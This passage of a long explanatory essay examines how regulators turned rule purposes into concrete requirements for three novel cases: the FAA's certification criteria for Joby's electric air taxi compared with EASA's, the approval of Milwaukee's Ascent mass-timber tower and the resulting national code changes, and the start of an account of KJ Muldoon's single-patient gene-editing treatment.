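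One commenter asked the FAA to remove the pilot's choice of landing place and require only a controlled descent, but the agency refused. A parachute for the whole aircraft might have met the commenter's proposed requirement, but it would have left the pilot unable to avoid a road or a crowd. Another commenter pointed out that air taxis will fly over cities and asked the FAA to protect people on the ground. The FAA replied that protecting the occupants from serious injury inherently gives some protection to everyone else. This is not very convincing, because a landing gentle enough for the passengers could still kill somebody underneath. The pilot's ability to choose where to land probably protects people on the ground more.

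The final version also covers more situations than the proposal did. It applies whenever the aircraft can no longer produce the thrust it needs to keep flying and land safely, whatever the reason. The FAA mentioned mistakes in the cockpit, running out of energy and improper maintenance as possible causes. A drained battery or a maintenance error can affect several of the aircraft's six engines at once. Without the broader wording, the designer might argue that the criterion was irrelevant because all six engines would never fail together.

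Some commenters asked whether a safety analysis or restrictions on how the aircraft flies could prove compliance. The FAA said this was outside the scope of the criteria. It had not yet accepted any industry standards for powered-lift, so it would settle each means of compliance with Joby through issue papers. The public can therefore read what Joby's aircraft must be able to do after losing power, but not what evidence the FAA will accept.

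### When an engine pushes too hard

The proposed criteria required the aircraft to remain safe after a "critical loss of thrust". The FAA took this phrase from older rules, where it meant the complete failure of an engine. On a conventional airplane, complete failure is usually the engine problem that most impairs the pilot's control of the aircraft.

Commenters found the phrase confusing when applied to Joby's design, and the FAA agreed that it was inadequate. Computers on the JAS4-1 continually adjust the thrust of each propeller to control the aircraft's path. In a hover, too much thrust on one side can roll the aircraft, as can too little on the other. An engine may also tilt to the wrong angle or stick at its old one, so that it pushes in the wrong direction. An aircraft could cope with the loss of an engine and still be vulnerable to excess thrust or a wrongly tilted engine.

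The final criteria replace the phrase with *critical change of thrust*. This means the "most adverse effect on performance or handling qualities" that can result from failures of the propulsion or flight controls, alone or in combination, excluding any failures that Joby shows to be extremely improbable. There may be more than one such case, since the failure that most reduces the aircraft's ability to climb may not be the one that makes it hardest to control. The definition also addressed a complaint that it might be impossible to work out the aircraft's performance after every possible partial loss of power, because Joby can concentrate on the worst cases once it has found them.

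The proposal also assumed that the pilot could take over manually if the system that controls thrust failed, and it set an acceptable failure rate for the system on that basis. This assumption makes sense for an airplane with one or two engines. Commenters argued that a pilot was unlikely to be able to keep Joby's aircraft safe by controlling thrust manually, and that a failure of the system might be catastrophic. The FAA agreed and deleted the figure. Joby must now determine the acceptable rate by analysing the aircraft as a whole.

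Both corrections came from applying engineering knowledge to the purpose of a rule and required no insight into the people at the FAA. They also show that a regulator can copy an unstated assumption into rules it writes specifically for a novel design. Outside readers, some of them Joby's competitors, had to point these assumptions out.

Electric power required similar changes elsewhere:

- The FAA left out a rule on contaminated fuel, because stored electricity cannot pick up physical contaminants as liquid fuel can.
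- Its existing fire guidance mostly assumed burning kerosene or aviation gasoline, so it wrote broader fire requirements that also cover batteries and high-voltage wiring.
- Helicopter rules require fuel systems to survive a crash without creating further hazards. The FAA applied the same purpose to Joby's batteries and, at a commenter's suggestion, extended the protection to emergency crews.

Several commenters wanted the FAA to write specific battery requirements for hazards such as the spread of fire, punctures and toxic leaks. The agency acknowledged the hazards but said its general requirements already covered them and it would develop detailed safety objectives and means of compliance for Joby's design. That choice makes battery safety depend almost entirely on the quality of the tests, which outsiders cannot judge from the criteria. More detailed criteria would not necessarily have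 made the batteries safer, though, as the 787's nine conditions showed.

### Wind and birds

Two smaller requirements changed for reasons that had less to do with the physics of the aircraft. The first concerned wind. The FAA's proposal required Joby's aircraft to land safely in winds up to a limit "appropriate for the aircraft", without giving a figure. Several commenters asked for a minimum. The final criteria require the pilot to be able to control the aircraft in winds of at least 17 knots (about 20 miles per hour) from any direction while the propellers hold it up.

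The FAA took the 17-knot figure from the helicopter rules. That is a sensible way to make a new aircraft as safe as existing ones, but it does not show that 17 knots is right for landing among tall buildings. When a commenter raised the problem of gusts in cities, the FAA replied that such details did not belong in the section under discussion.

The other requirement concerned bird strikes, which the FAA expected to be a greater threat to Joby's aircraft than to helicopters. The aircraft would fly at similar heights but hover less and spend more time at high speed, and its quietness would give birds less warning. The proposal therefore required it to withstand a collision with a 2.2-pound bird and to carry a device, such as a light, to help birds avoid it. Helicopter manufacturers use the same weight in tests. It was slightly below the 2.5-pound median that an advisory group had found for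 birds in damaging helicopter strikes.

Some commenters wanted a heavier bird, some a lighter one, and some no requirement at all. The FAA kept the 2.2-pound bird because large helicopters that meet the same standard have a good service record. It also kept a separate requirement that the propellers withstand a 4-pound bird, again citing experience in service. However, it dropped the proposed requirement for a bird deterrent device. In 2022, the agency had written that research, testing and use had shown such devices to be effective. In 2024, it agreed with commenters that the data were insufficient to require one, but encouraged Joby to consider fitting one.

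The bird rules had the same purpose in both years, so a designer could not have worked out from it whether to leave room for a deterrent. That depended on how much evidence the FAA wanted before requiring one, and the agency changed its mind about that after reading the comments.

### Two levels of performance

Airbus, the pilots' association, the European regulator and others wanted a higher safety target than the FAA had proposed. The FAA responded by adding an optional higher level. Joby must now meet the requirements for either "essential" or "increased" performance, and it can seek approval for both, with different operating limits for each.

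The two levels differ mainly in what the aircraft must do after a critical change of thrust. With essential performance, it must remain under control and land without requiring exceptional skill, strength or alertness from the pilot, but it does not have to reach its destination or any other planned landing site. If the change happens during take-off, the pilot must be able to stop or land safely from any point on the path up to a height of 50 feet.

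With increased performance, the aircraft must be able to climb to a safe altitude after a failure, clear of obstacles, and fly on to its destination or an alternative landing site. Its take-off has a decision point, which may be a speed, a height or both. The pilot must be able to stop or land if the failure comes before that point, and the aircraft must be able to keep climbing if it comes afterwards. While its propellers are carrying some or all of the weight, it must climb at least 100 feet per minute at 200 feet above the take-off surface, and at least 150 feet per minute at 1,000 feet. The FAA based these climb requirements on its small-airplane rules and on the stricter of its standards for small helicopters.

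### The European version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft in 2019. That condition also has two levels, "basic" and "enhanced", which the FAA described as similar to its own. Several commenters urged the FAA to adopt the European text, but the FAA declined.

| | FAA criteria for Joby | EASA special condition |
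|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Essential: controlled flight and landing, not necessarily at a planned site | Basic: controlled emergency landing |
| Higher level | Increased: flight on to the destination or an alternative site | Enhanced: flight on to the destination or an alternative site |
| Who must meet the higher level | Nobody, since the applicant chooses | Aircraft that carry passengers commercially or fly over congested areas |
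| Rule that no single failure may be catastrophic | Applies at both levels | Applies at the enhanced level |
| Maximum rate for each catastrophic type of failure | No figure in the criteria | One in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹) at the enhanced level |

The most important difference is who must meet the higher level. EASA ties the design standard to the aircraft's use, so an air taxi with paying passengers must be able to keep flying after a failure. The FAA explained that its criteria cover only design approval and that it approves operations separately. Both agencies want to protect air taxi passengers, but they differ on which set of rules should do it.

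FAA and EASA officials met for three days in the autumn of 2023 to bring their requirements for powered-lift aircraft closer together. After that meeting, the FAA added a sentence to Joby's criteria requiring the company to prevent any single failure from having a catastrophic effect, a rule that EASA applied only at the enhanced level. An engineer might have thought the requirement wise, but could hardly have foreseen that a meeting about powered-lift aircraft in general would lead the FAA to add it to Joby's certification basis a year after the proposal.

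The European figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the standards for airliners. When regulators developed those, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 types of system failure that could be catastrophic, and divided the permitted risk equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each type of failure

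For small single-engine airplanes, the FAA used the same method with different inputs. The fatal accident rate when flying on instruments was about one in 10,000 hours, and the agency assumed only ten catastrophic types of failure:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each type of failure

Each target therefore reflects the accident record of a particular kind of aircraft. Air taxis have no such record, so a regulator has to decide which older aircraft they should match. EASA in effect chose airliners for air taxis with paying passengers. The FAA (2024) published a draft policy that June extending its "safety continuum" to powered-lift. Under this principle, requirements should become stricter as aircraft get larger and carry more people. For aircraft comparable to Joby's, the draft target was 10⁻⁸, ten times the European rate.

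Suppose that 1,000 air taxis each fly 1,000 hours a year, and that each has 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, all occurring exactly as often as the target permits. The fleet would have one catastrophic failure every ten years under the European target and one every year under the draft American target. Real designs should do better, because most types of failure would occur much less often than the target permits.

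The draft also set stricter requirements for powered-lift aircraft that carry passengers for hire, which brought it closer to the European approach. The Air Current reported that the FAA then postponed the final policy to take account of what it was learning from current projects. The FAA dropped the distinction from the final policy, which came out more than two years after the draft. According to The Air Current, the final version has four levels based only on seats and weight, as with airplanes and helicopters. Many commenters had criticised the draft for departing from the FAA's existing practice and warned of unintended consequences for the rest of the industry.

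The European and American texts differ even though the two agencies know the same physics and have much the same purpose. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets has to meet both sets of criteria. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies have since agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of their certification routes.

### A standard text for later applicants

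The FAA (2024) issued separate criteria that May for Archer Aviation, one of Joby's competitors. The agency then used its experience with these early projects to write standard criteria, which it published in July 2025 in Advisory Circular 21.17-4, *Type Certification*. These criteria are for powered-lift aircraft that weigh no more than 12,500 pounds, have at most six passenger seats and use battery-powered engines to drive their propellers.

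If the FAA decides that a design needs only these criteria, unchanged, it can adopt them without publishing them again for comment. If an unusual feature of the design makes them inadequate, the FAA can write further criteria but must publish those for comment. Applicants can also propose the criteria from an earlier aircraft, and the FAA will check whether they are out of date.

Much of what the FAA worked out for Joby is in the standard text, including the "critical change of thrust", the 17-knot wind requirement, the two performance levels and the emergency landing that replaces gliding or autorotation. The agency revised some of the numbers. For increased performance, it lowered the minimum climb gradient with all engines working from 8.3 percent to 4.5 percent. The requirements for climbing after a failure are now all gradients, including 2.5 percent at 200 feet, whereas Joby's criteria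 used feet per minute for flight on the propellers.

The circular also covers flight testing. The FAA normally requires a period of flying to show that an aircraft's equipment works reliably, but it concluded that powered-lift aircraft no longer fit the assumptions behind that rule and "lack a pedigree of operational experience". It expects at least 300 hours of flying, although an applicant may be able to replace some of those hours with ground tests if the agency agrees.

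A company that starts designing an air taxi now can read what Joby and the FAA took years to settle. It has less need to guess what the agency wants, and it doesn't need to know about the internal dispute that produced the current route. Beta Technologies, another developer, called the circular a "critical achievement" that would make certification more predictable, according to Flying's *Horizons Continue to Expand for Advanced Air Mobility*.

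Under the standard text, each applicant must still agree on means of compliance with the FAA, so much of the negotiation remains. But a later design that appears to fit the standard criteria will not go through the kind of public review that Joby's proposal did. Commenters in that review found the flaw in the proposal's assumption about manual control and helped to replace "critical loss of thrust". If a later design breaks an assumption in the standard criteria, the applicant or the FAA will have to notice without such comments.

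### The position at the end of 2026

No electric air taxi received an FAA type certificate in 2026, and companies again postponed their launches, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Joby's application passed its eighth anniversary in November. The FAA's change of route doesn't explain all of that time, because Joby also had to develop and test an aircraft with little precedent, and conventional types can take nearly as long.

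*Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (Ryan, 2026) describes a bill that would address the delays by requiring the FAA to publish a certification plan for these aircraft, with expected time ranges. Developers would know more about how the agency intends to proceed, but the agency could still change its approach.

Some aircraft can fly in limited ways before they have a type certificate. In June 2025, the White House ordered a pilot programme to test electric air taxis and similar aircraft in uses ranging from passenger transport to medical logistics. In October 2026, the FAA gave Beta the first "special airworthiness market survey certificate", which allows the company to conduct flight operations (dpa-AFX, *FAA Issues Special Airworthiness Market Survey Certificate For EVTOL Aircraft*, 2026). According to AIN's headline for the year, air taxis flew real routes but earned no fares.

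## Tall timber buildings: from one city's approval to a national code

Mass timber is wood in pieces large enough to carry a big building, made by gluing smaller boards together. In glued-laminated timber (glulam), the boards all run in the same direction, which suits beams and columns. In cross-laminated timber (CLT), each layer lies at right angles to the next, which gives stiff panels for floors and walls. These products can support a tower, but until recently US building codes limited timber buildings to 85 feet and, depending on their use, five or six storeys.

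The International Code Council set up a committee in December 2015 to write national rules for taller timber buildings. In May 2018, before any of those rules were in force, a developer's team approached the city of Milwaukee about a single tower, which now stands 284 feet high. The committee and Milwaukee's officials were working on much the same questions in parallel, whereas air taxis got their standard text only after the FAA had negotiated with Joby.

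### Why timber stopped at 85 feet

Engineering News-Record, a construction magazine, attributes the limit largely to concern for firefighters. The code committee explains it more fully in the International Code Council's *ICC Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings Responds to Concerns Raised* (2018). One reason, as with the 75-foot line for high-rises, is that most fire departments' ladders reach about 80 feet in practice. Above that, crews connect their hoses to standpipes, fixed vertical water pipes inside the building.

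The code stopped timber at that height partly because a timber frame can burn. The reach of ladders can't be the only reason, since the code let the most fire-resistant concrete buildings rise to any height. A fire in a concrete building runs out of fuel once the contents have burned, whereas a timber frame may feed the fire and lose strength while firefighters are inside. The limit is therefore meant to ensure that a fire does not bring the building down before the occupants have left and the firefighters have finished, and anyone who wants to build higher has to achieve that in some other way.

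### How thick wood survives a fire

Wood in a fire turns to char from the outside in. Char has no strength, but it insulates the wood beneath, so the burning slows down as the char gets thicker. Breneman (2026), in a guide for engineers, sets out the standard US calculation:

depth of char in inches = 1.5 × t^0.813

Here t is the time in hours that the wood spends in a standard test fire. Heat also weakens some of the wood behind the char. Engineers allow for this by multiplying the char depth by 1.2, treating all the wood within that distance of the surface as lost and everything deeper as sound.

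The table applies the method to two square columns burning on all four sides.

| Time in the fire | Char | Wood treated as lost, each side | Section left, 12-inch column | Section left, 24-inch column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 in | 1.8 in | 49% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 2.6 in | 3.2 in | 22% | 54% |
| 3 hours (extrapolated) | 3.7 in | 4.4 in | 7% | 40% |

A timber column can lose almost half its cross-section in a fire and still stand, because engineers normally keep the load far below what would break it. The fire calculation removes that margin and uses the average breaking strength, which for bending is 2.85 times the ordinary design value. The accepted method covers ratings only up to two hours, but the main columns of the tallest buildings generally need three.

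Charring protects the column, but the burning wood still adds to the fire. Hoehler, Su and colleagues, in *Fire Safety Challenges of Tall Wood Buildings*, burned six furnished rooms made of CLT. The outcome depended heavily on the ventilation and on how much CLT was exposed. Covering the timber with gypsum board (drywall) could delay or prevent its involvement in the fire. A designer therefore has to decide both how thick the timber must be and how much of it can be left exposed.

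### Framework

Framework, a 12-storey, 148-foot building planned for Portland, Oregon, was the first tall timber project in the United States to get a permit under the alternative-materials provision, which lets an official approve what the code does not prescribe. Its designers used fire and earthquake engineering to convince the city that it would perform as well as a 12-storey concrete building. It received its permit in 2017, but the developers then ran into financial trouble and never built it.

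Framework's test results were still useful. A $1.5 million prize for tall wood buildings had paid for two-hour fire tests of CLT, and Framework's team had used federal grants to test a beam-to-column connector under load for two hours. According to Fernandez, Komp and Peronto, three of the structural engineers on the Milwaukee tower, no connector then on the market had a tested two-hour rating. The tower used Framework's connector wherever the joints were exposed. The Milwaukee team also took on Framework's fire engineer, David Barber.

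The Milwaukee team could reuse the physical evidence without having to persuade anyone that Portland's officials had been right, because a CLT panel burns the same way in both cities.

### Ascent

The Milwaukee building, Ascent, has 19 storeys of timber apartments above six storeys of concrete parking. Concrete shafts around the stairs and lifts run its full height. Nobody on the original team had in-depth experience with mass timber.

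In May 2018, the architect, Jason Korb, took an early version to Preston Cole, head of the city's Department of Neighborhood Services. The project needed Cole's signature. "If he wasn't into it, no way would we go forward," Korb told Engineering News-Record. Cole, a forester, liked the idea. That July, he directed the committee that reviews variances (permissions to depart from particular code requirements) to find a way to get the tower approved without compromising public safety.

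The people involved describe the legal route differently. A city official told the magazine that the alternative-materials provision was unavailable because Wisconsin does not adopt the chapter of the national code that contains it. Fernandez and colleagues say that the approach rested partly on that provision. According to *Ascent Tower* (Komp 2024), the team sought approval under a similar section of Wisconsin's own code, which probably explains the discrepancy. The state text allows materials that "meet the intent" of the code if there is enough test data to prove it, so the team's task was much the same whichever account is right.

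The committee departed from its usual process by inviting two senior fire officials to advise it. Mark Gardetto, a committee member, said the committee would have denied the petition without the fire department's acceptance. Aaron Lipski, the acting fire chief, recalled the "seeming lunacy of building a high-rise out of wood" and said live-burn results and international data had overcome his doubts. His deputy, Erich Roden, already knew something about mass timber from his work with a testing organisation and the firefighters' union, though the Ascent team did not know this when it first approached the city.

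Much of what the city required dealt with firefighters' work inside the building:

- The stairwells are concrete, and the public corridors have extra fire protection.
- Two separate water supplies feed the sprinklers and standpipes, in case one fails.
- The builders had to have a working standpipe in place before the first timber went up, because an unfinished timber building has few other defences against fire.
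- Each apartment has enhanced smoke detection.

The city also required a three-hour fire rating for the columns and a two-hour rating for the beams and floors. Framework's tests helped with the two-hour ratings, but nobody had measured how glulam chars beyond two hours, so in 2019 the Forest Products Laboratory in Madison, part of the US Forest Service, burned unprotected glulam columns for three and a half hours. The wood charred more slowly in the third hour than in the second, as the formula would predict, and the laboratory concluded that columns with enough extra thickness qualified for three hours. Ascent's exposed columns have an extra 4 inches, roughly what the two-hour formula gives when extended to three hours.

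The columns in the test carried no load, so the result shows how fast they char, but their remaining strength has to be calculated. The USDA Forest Service also had an interest in the outcome. Its *World's tallest timber building opens* (2022) describes mass timber as a priority that the agency is "championing and investing in". But the team made the data public, so other engineers can check it.

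About half the timber in the finished building is exposed. The rest is behind drywall, often to save money. An exposed column needs several extra inches of wood, and there was little point in paying for that in a bathroom or closet.

One of the city's safeguards was weaker than it looks, because Thornton Tomasetti, the firm that designed the structure, also acted as its special inspector during construction. Fernandez and colleagues, who work at the firm, describe this as an additional check. It put people who understood the design on the site, but an inspector from another firm would have been more likely to question the design itself.

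### The commissioner leaves

Cole left in January 2019 to run the state's Department of Natural Resources. The city had been open to the project but had not formally agreed to a variance, and Korb called his departure a scare. The team kept working with the variance committee, answered its questions with studies and outside experts, and could show it the column test by the end of the year. Cole's successor, Erica Roberts, was also enthusiastic about tall timber. She granted the variance on 24 July 2020, and by then the tower had grown to 25 storeys.

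Cole's personal interest mattered at the start. If he had opposed the idea, the team would have given up before commissioning any fire tests. By 2020 a committee and a body of evidence supported the case, and it survived his departure. It is hard to say how much of that was luck, because Roberts liked the project. We can't tell from Ascent what a sceptical commissioner would have done with the same evidence.

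Korb called the early meetings with building and fire officials "coalition-building", according to Dezeen's *World's tallest timber tower replaced by forest growth*. Roberts similarly advises other developers to apply before the design is settled, when a team can still change it cheaply in response to an official's concerns.

### Six objectives and five fires

The national committee included building and fire officials, engineers, architects, testing laboratories and representatives of the materials industries. It discussed what a tall timber building should achieve at its first meeting, before it had any numbers to propose, according to the reasons given in the International Code Council's *403.3.2 High rise sprinkler water supply*. It adopted six objectives:

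1. In any reasonable scenario, the building must not collapse even if the fuel burns out completely and the sprinklers do nothing.
2. A fire in the building must not expose its neighbours to unusually intense heat.
3. A fire next door must not be unusually likely to ignite the building.
4. Firefighters must not face unusual problems of access.
5. The exits must protect people for as long as they need to get out, plus a margin.
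6. The sprinklers must be highly reliable, especially where evacuation would take longer or collapse is more of a risk.

The first objective states the main purpose of the 85-foot limit. The word "unusual" in the next three makes other buildings the benchmark, much as the FAA judged the 787's composite structure against aluminium.

The committee then helped design five fire tests at a federal laboratory in Beltsville, Maryland. *Compartment Fire Testing of a Two-Story Mass Timber Building* (Zelinka, Hasburgh and colleagues, 2018) describes a structure with a furnished one-bedroom apartment on each level, a corridor and a stairwell. Gypsum board covered all the timber in some tests and none of it in others. The first three tests had no working sprinklers, and the testers fully opened the windows at the start to give the fire plenty of air. These fires reached about 20 megawatts, burned through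 the contents and died out without spreading beyond the apartment or bringing the structure down. Conditions in the corridor were typical of what firefighters face.

### Three new types of building

The 2021 International Building Code added three types of timber construction to the existing one. The limits below are for offices with sprinklers.

| Type | Maximum height | Fire rating of the main frame | Timber that may be exposed (2021) |
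|---|---|---|---|
| IV-A (new) | 18 storeys, 270 ft | 3 hours | None |
| IV-B (new) | 12 storeys, 180 ft | 2 hours | An area of ceiling equal to 20% of the floor, or of wall equal to 40% |
| IV-C (new) | 9 storeys, 85 ft | 2 hours | All |
| IV-HT (older) | 6 storeys, 85 ft | No set time, but minimum timber sizes | All |

The committee took the 180-foot height limit for Type IV-B from Type I-B, an existing category of concrete and steel building that nominally has the same two-hour rating. The code lets a Type I-B high-rise drop to one hour, but the committee did not allow this for timber. For Type IV-A, which has the same ratings as concrete towers of unlimited height, the committee simply multiplied 180 by 1.5. An early proposal allowed 360 feet and 24 storeys, but the committee cut this to 270 feet and 18 storeys after hearing people's reactions.

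An engineer who knew the six objectives could have predicted much of this scheme, such as longer ratings and more covering for taller buildings, but could not have derived the 270-foot limit. The committee reached that limit as a cautious judgement, partly in response to opinion.

The rule on water supply shows the same mixture. In other buildings, the code requires two water mains for the fire pumps above 420 feet, a height that comes from a calculation. One fire engine can supply water at 300 pounds per square inch, the highest outlet needs 100, and each foot of height uses up 0.433:

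(300 − 100) / 0.433 ≈ 461 feet

The code's writers subtracted a safety margin to set 420 feet as the height at which a building needs a second water main. For the two taller timber types, the committee wanted this requirement to start at 120 feet, because the frame might add fuel to the fire. It described 120 feet as "an appropriate height", citing the reach of fire trucks and the next threshold already in the code.

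Ascent would not qualify under any of these types. It exceeds the Type IV-A limits by 14 feet and seven storeys, and half of its timber is exposed, while Type IV-A allows none. Milwaukee's officials had examined the details of this one building for two years, and they accepted more than the national committee was willing to allow everywhere.

### Objections and replies

The proposals drew dozens of objections. The committee's replies don't name the objectors, but one wrote on behalf of member fire services, and others compared timber unfavourably with concrete, masonry and steel. Many of the replies are in a second International Code Council document, which has almost the same title as the first and covers a later round of public comment.

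Most fire departments cannot attack a fire on the upper floors of a tower as quickly as those in big cities can. The committee replied that each place must plan for its own needs, and that timber towers should pose no greater risk than other towers. This is a fair answer to the charge that timber is more dangerous, but a small town still has to decide whether its fire department can handle a fire in a tower.

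One objector calculated that a 6-inch wall charring at an inch an hour from both sides would have only 2 inches left after two hours. The committee answered that designers calculate how much wood will burn and add it to what the structure needs. The objector had underestimated the loss. By the standard method, such a wall would lose 3.2 inches from each side and have no strength left, so a designer who needed two hours under those conditions could not use it without fire protection.

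Others doubted that a two-storey test could represent an 18-storey building. The committee said a fire contained in one apartment behaves the same way on any floor. This argument is convincing for a fire that stays in the apartment, but the tests provide less evidence about one that has already spread across several floors.

The tests included no wind, which can drive a fire in a tall building. The committee called this objection a "red herring" because air rushed in through the open windows at almost 15 miles per hour and the standard tests for other materials have no wind either. The second reason is weaker than the first, because wind might affect a building with a combustible frame differently.

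In some earlier tests, the glue between layers of cross-laminated timber (CLT) failed in the heat. Charred wood then fell away and exposed fresh wood, which could make a shrinking fire grow again. The industry tightened its product standard in 2018. *Tall Wood Buildings and Related Code Changes* (2018) describes a 240-minute test in which falling char must not cause the fire to grow again as it cools. The committee said retests with the newer panels had confirmed the improvement.

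The better glue later led to a change in the code. WoodWorks' *Compartment Fire Testing for Exposed Wood in Tall Timber Structures* (2020) pointed out that the limits on exposed timber came from tests of the older panels. *Fire Safe implementation of visible mass timber in tall buildings* (Brandon, Sjöström and colleagues, 2020) reported five more tests with panels made to the new standard, which exposed up to twice the floor area in timber. In the test with only the ceiling exposed, the fire did not grow again. The 2024 edition of the code lets designers of 12-storey buildings leave the whole ceiling exposed.

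### Columns that fail after the fire

More recent experiments show that timber columns can fail while a fire is dying down, which the fire ratings do not cover. In *Testing timber columns for resistance until fire burnout*, Gernay, Ma and colleagues tested loaded glulam columns through this phase. In earlier work, they had heated two 11-inch columns with a nominal one-hour rating for only 15 minutes and then let the furnace cool. Both failed during the cooling, one after 98 minutes and the other after 153. Heat kept moving inwards after the flames had gone, and timber weakens badly at temperatures as low as 100°C.

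Thicker columns, up to 16 inches across, lasted longer in room fires. They still failed more than 10 hours after ignition because parts of them kept smouldering. A column of the original size survived when the researchers applied water 35 minutes into the fire.

A fire rating measures how long a column holds up while a furnace heats it. Anyone who uses the rating as evidence that the column will survive the whole fire tacitly assumes that the danger ends when the heating does. The committee's first objective concerns complete burnout without sprinklers, so a three-hour rating alone does not show that a building meets it. The Beltsville tests are better evidence because that structure carried a load and survived burnout, but gypsum board covered all or most of the timber in the tests without sprinklers.

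None of this shows that Ascent is unsafe. Most of its columns are thicker than the ones that failed, and it has sprinklers with two water supplies. But the failures do suggest that firefighters should look for smouldering timber long after the flames are out, and that designers of buildings with a lot of exposed timber should calculate what happens during cooling.

### Using the new text in places with old codes

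Some states moved early to adopt the new timber rules. A proposal to the Washington State Building Code Council (2019) argued that testing had shown taller timber buildings could "meet the intent of the code". Where an older code still applies, officials can use the newer one as evidence. In a guide for officials who still enforce the 2018 code, the American Wood Council (2025), an industry body, recommends using the alternative-materials provision to approve buildings that follow the 2024 rules. An official who does this doesn't have to judge the fire science from scratch, although the decision is still discretionary.

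Wisconsin is trying to write down the procedure as well. In August 2021, its Department of Safety and Professional Services set up a task force on mass timber. The members listed by The Daily Reporter (2021) included Roden from the fire department, one of Ascent's engineers, a Milwaukee building official and a scientist from the laboratory that burned the columns. Korb joined later. The group knows how the approval worked from every side, but most of its members also took part in a project they regard as a success.

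The task force's draft guidebook of December 2025, issued through the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, adopts the national committee's six objectives and sets out four steps:

1. The team meets building and fire officials while the design is still a concept.
2. It proposes a route to approval and the tests it will supply, and the official accepts or rejects that plan.
3. It petitions for each variance, naming the section of the code, the change it wants and the intent of the section. The official may approve the petition with conditions.
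4. It submits the drawings, calculations and test reports.

The second step would have helped the Ascent team, which began without knowing what evidence the city would want. The third requires every applicant to argue from the purpose of a rule. The guidebook is more permissive than the national code in that it sets no general limit on exposed beams, columns and floors that meet their fire ratings. It recommends a three-hour rating for the main frame of buildings above 12 storeys. Given the later column tests, this approach relies heavily on the ratings, though the draft does tell designers to consider how much strength a structure keeps after fire damage.

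The procedure still relies heavily on individual judgement. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Proposed draft for Mass Timber Task Force Guide* (2023) suggested that every building above 12 storeys should have an independent review panel, chosen by the building official. In the 2025 draft, the official decides whether a panel is needed, and the owner or design team picks its members, subject to the official's approval. This is more flexible, but a cautious official and an enthusiastic one could put the same tower through very different reviews. The task force is only advisory, and it was still discussing the text at its December meeting.

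Ascent opened in July 2022 as the world's tallest timber building. The developer Neutral planned a taller one in Milwaukee, the Edison, with 32 storeys of timber and concrete. It stopped work in September 2025 with only the foundation in place, citing tariffs and inflation. In June 2026, a court awarded the contractor $11.3 million, clearing the way for foreclosure, according to Engineering News-Record's *Contractor Wins $11.3M Judgment in Milwaukee Timber Tower Lawsuit*. Korb's firm has been working on a tower in St Louis that he expected to be taller than Ascent.

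## Gene editing for a single patient

The laboratory in Madison could burn timber columns before anyone moved into Ascent. Laboratory tests are a weaker guide to new drugs, because many drugs that work in animals fail in people. US law therefore requires evidence from patients before a company may sell a drug. Since 1962, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the law defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

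The purpose of this requirement is unusually easy to find because the FDA, the drug regulator, states it in a regulation, 21 CFR 314.126. A clinical study should "distinguish the effect of a drug from other influences", such as spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Patients sometimes get better on their own, and both they and their doctors may see an improvement because they hope for one.

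A randomised controlled trial deals with all of these. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, so the two groups differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The comparison group shows how patients would have recovered or declined without the drug. If neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, hope affects both groups equally.

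The regulation allows other designs, including a *historical control*, in which researchers compare treated patients with earlier, untreated ones. It reserves historical controls mostly for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality or drugs whose effect is self-evident.

A treatment built for one child's mutation can't be tested in a randomised trial, because there is nobody else to assign to either group. With an ordinary drug, doctors can sometimes switch a single patient between the drug and a placebo and compare the two periods. They can't do that with gene editing, because the change to the patient's DNA is permanent.

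### KJ Muldoon's treatment

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver converts it into urea. CPS1 is the enzyme that carries out the first step of this conversion. Without it, ammonia builds up within days of birth and damages the brain. According to the review *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half of babies with the early form die in infancy. Survivors need a low-protein diet, drugs that remove nitrogen, and eventually a liver transplant.

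KJ had inherited a different faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong letter had turned the three-letter DNA "word" CAG into TAG, which signals the cell to stop building the enzyme. A *base editor* can correct this kind of error without cutting through both strands of the DNA. The treatment works in four steps:

1. Tiny fatty particles carry two kinds of RNA through the blood to the liver. One contains the instructions for making the editor, and the other is a *guide RNA* that matches the faulty stretch of DNA.
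2. Liver cells take up the particles and make the editor.
3. The guide RNA leads the editor to the mutation. On the strand opposite the wrong T, the editor changes an A into a letter that the cell reads as G.
4. The cell then pairs the new letter with a C, which restores CAG.

The particles and the RNA soon break down, but the correction remains.

Musunuru, Grandinetti and colleagues described the case in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025). The team, led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru in Philadelphia, began work as soon as KJ was diagnosed. They put his mutation into human liver cells and tried different editors and guides until they found a combination that corrected it. They then tested the treatment in mice with the same mutation, checked its safety in monkeys, and searched human cells for edits in the wrong places. This work took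 about six months.

The team asked the FDA to allow the treatment as an investigational drug for one patient, and the agency agreed within a week. Without the treatment, KJ might have suffered brain damage or died while waiting for a transplant.

KJ received his first infusion at about seven months of age and his second at about eight months, as *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record* also records. The first dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the second was 0.3. He could eat more protein after the first dose, and his doctors halved his nitrogen-removing medication after the second. He also recovered from viral infections, which often set off an ammonia crisis in children with this disease. The paper reported no serious adverse events. He had a third dose in April 2025 and went home in June.

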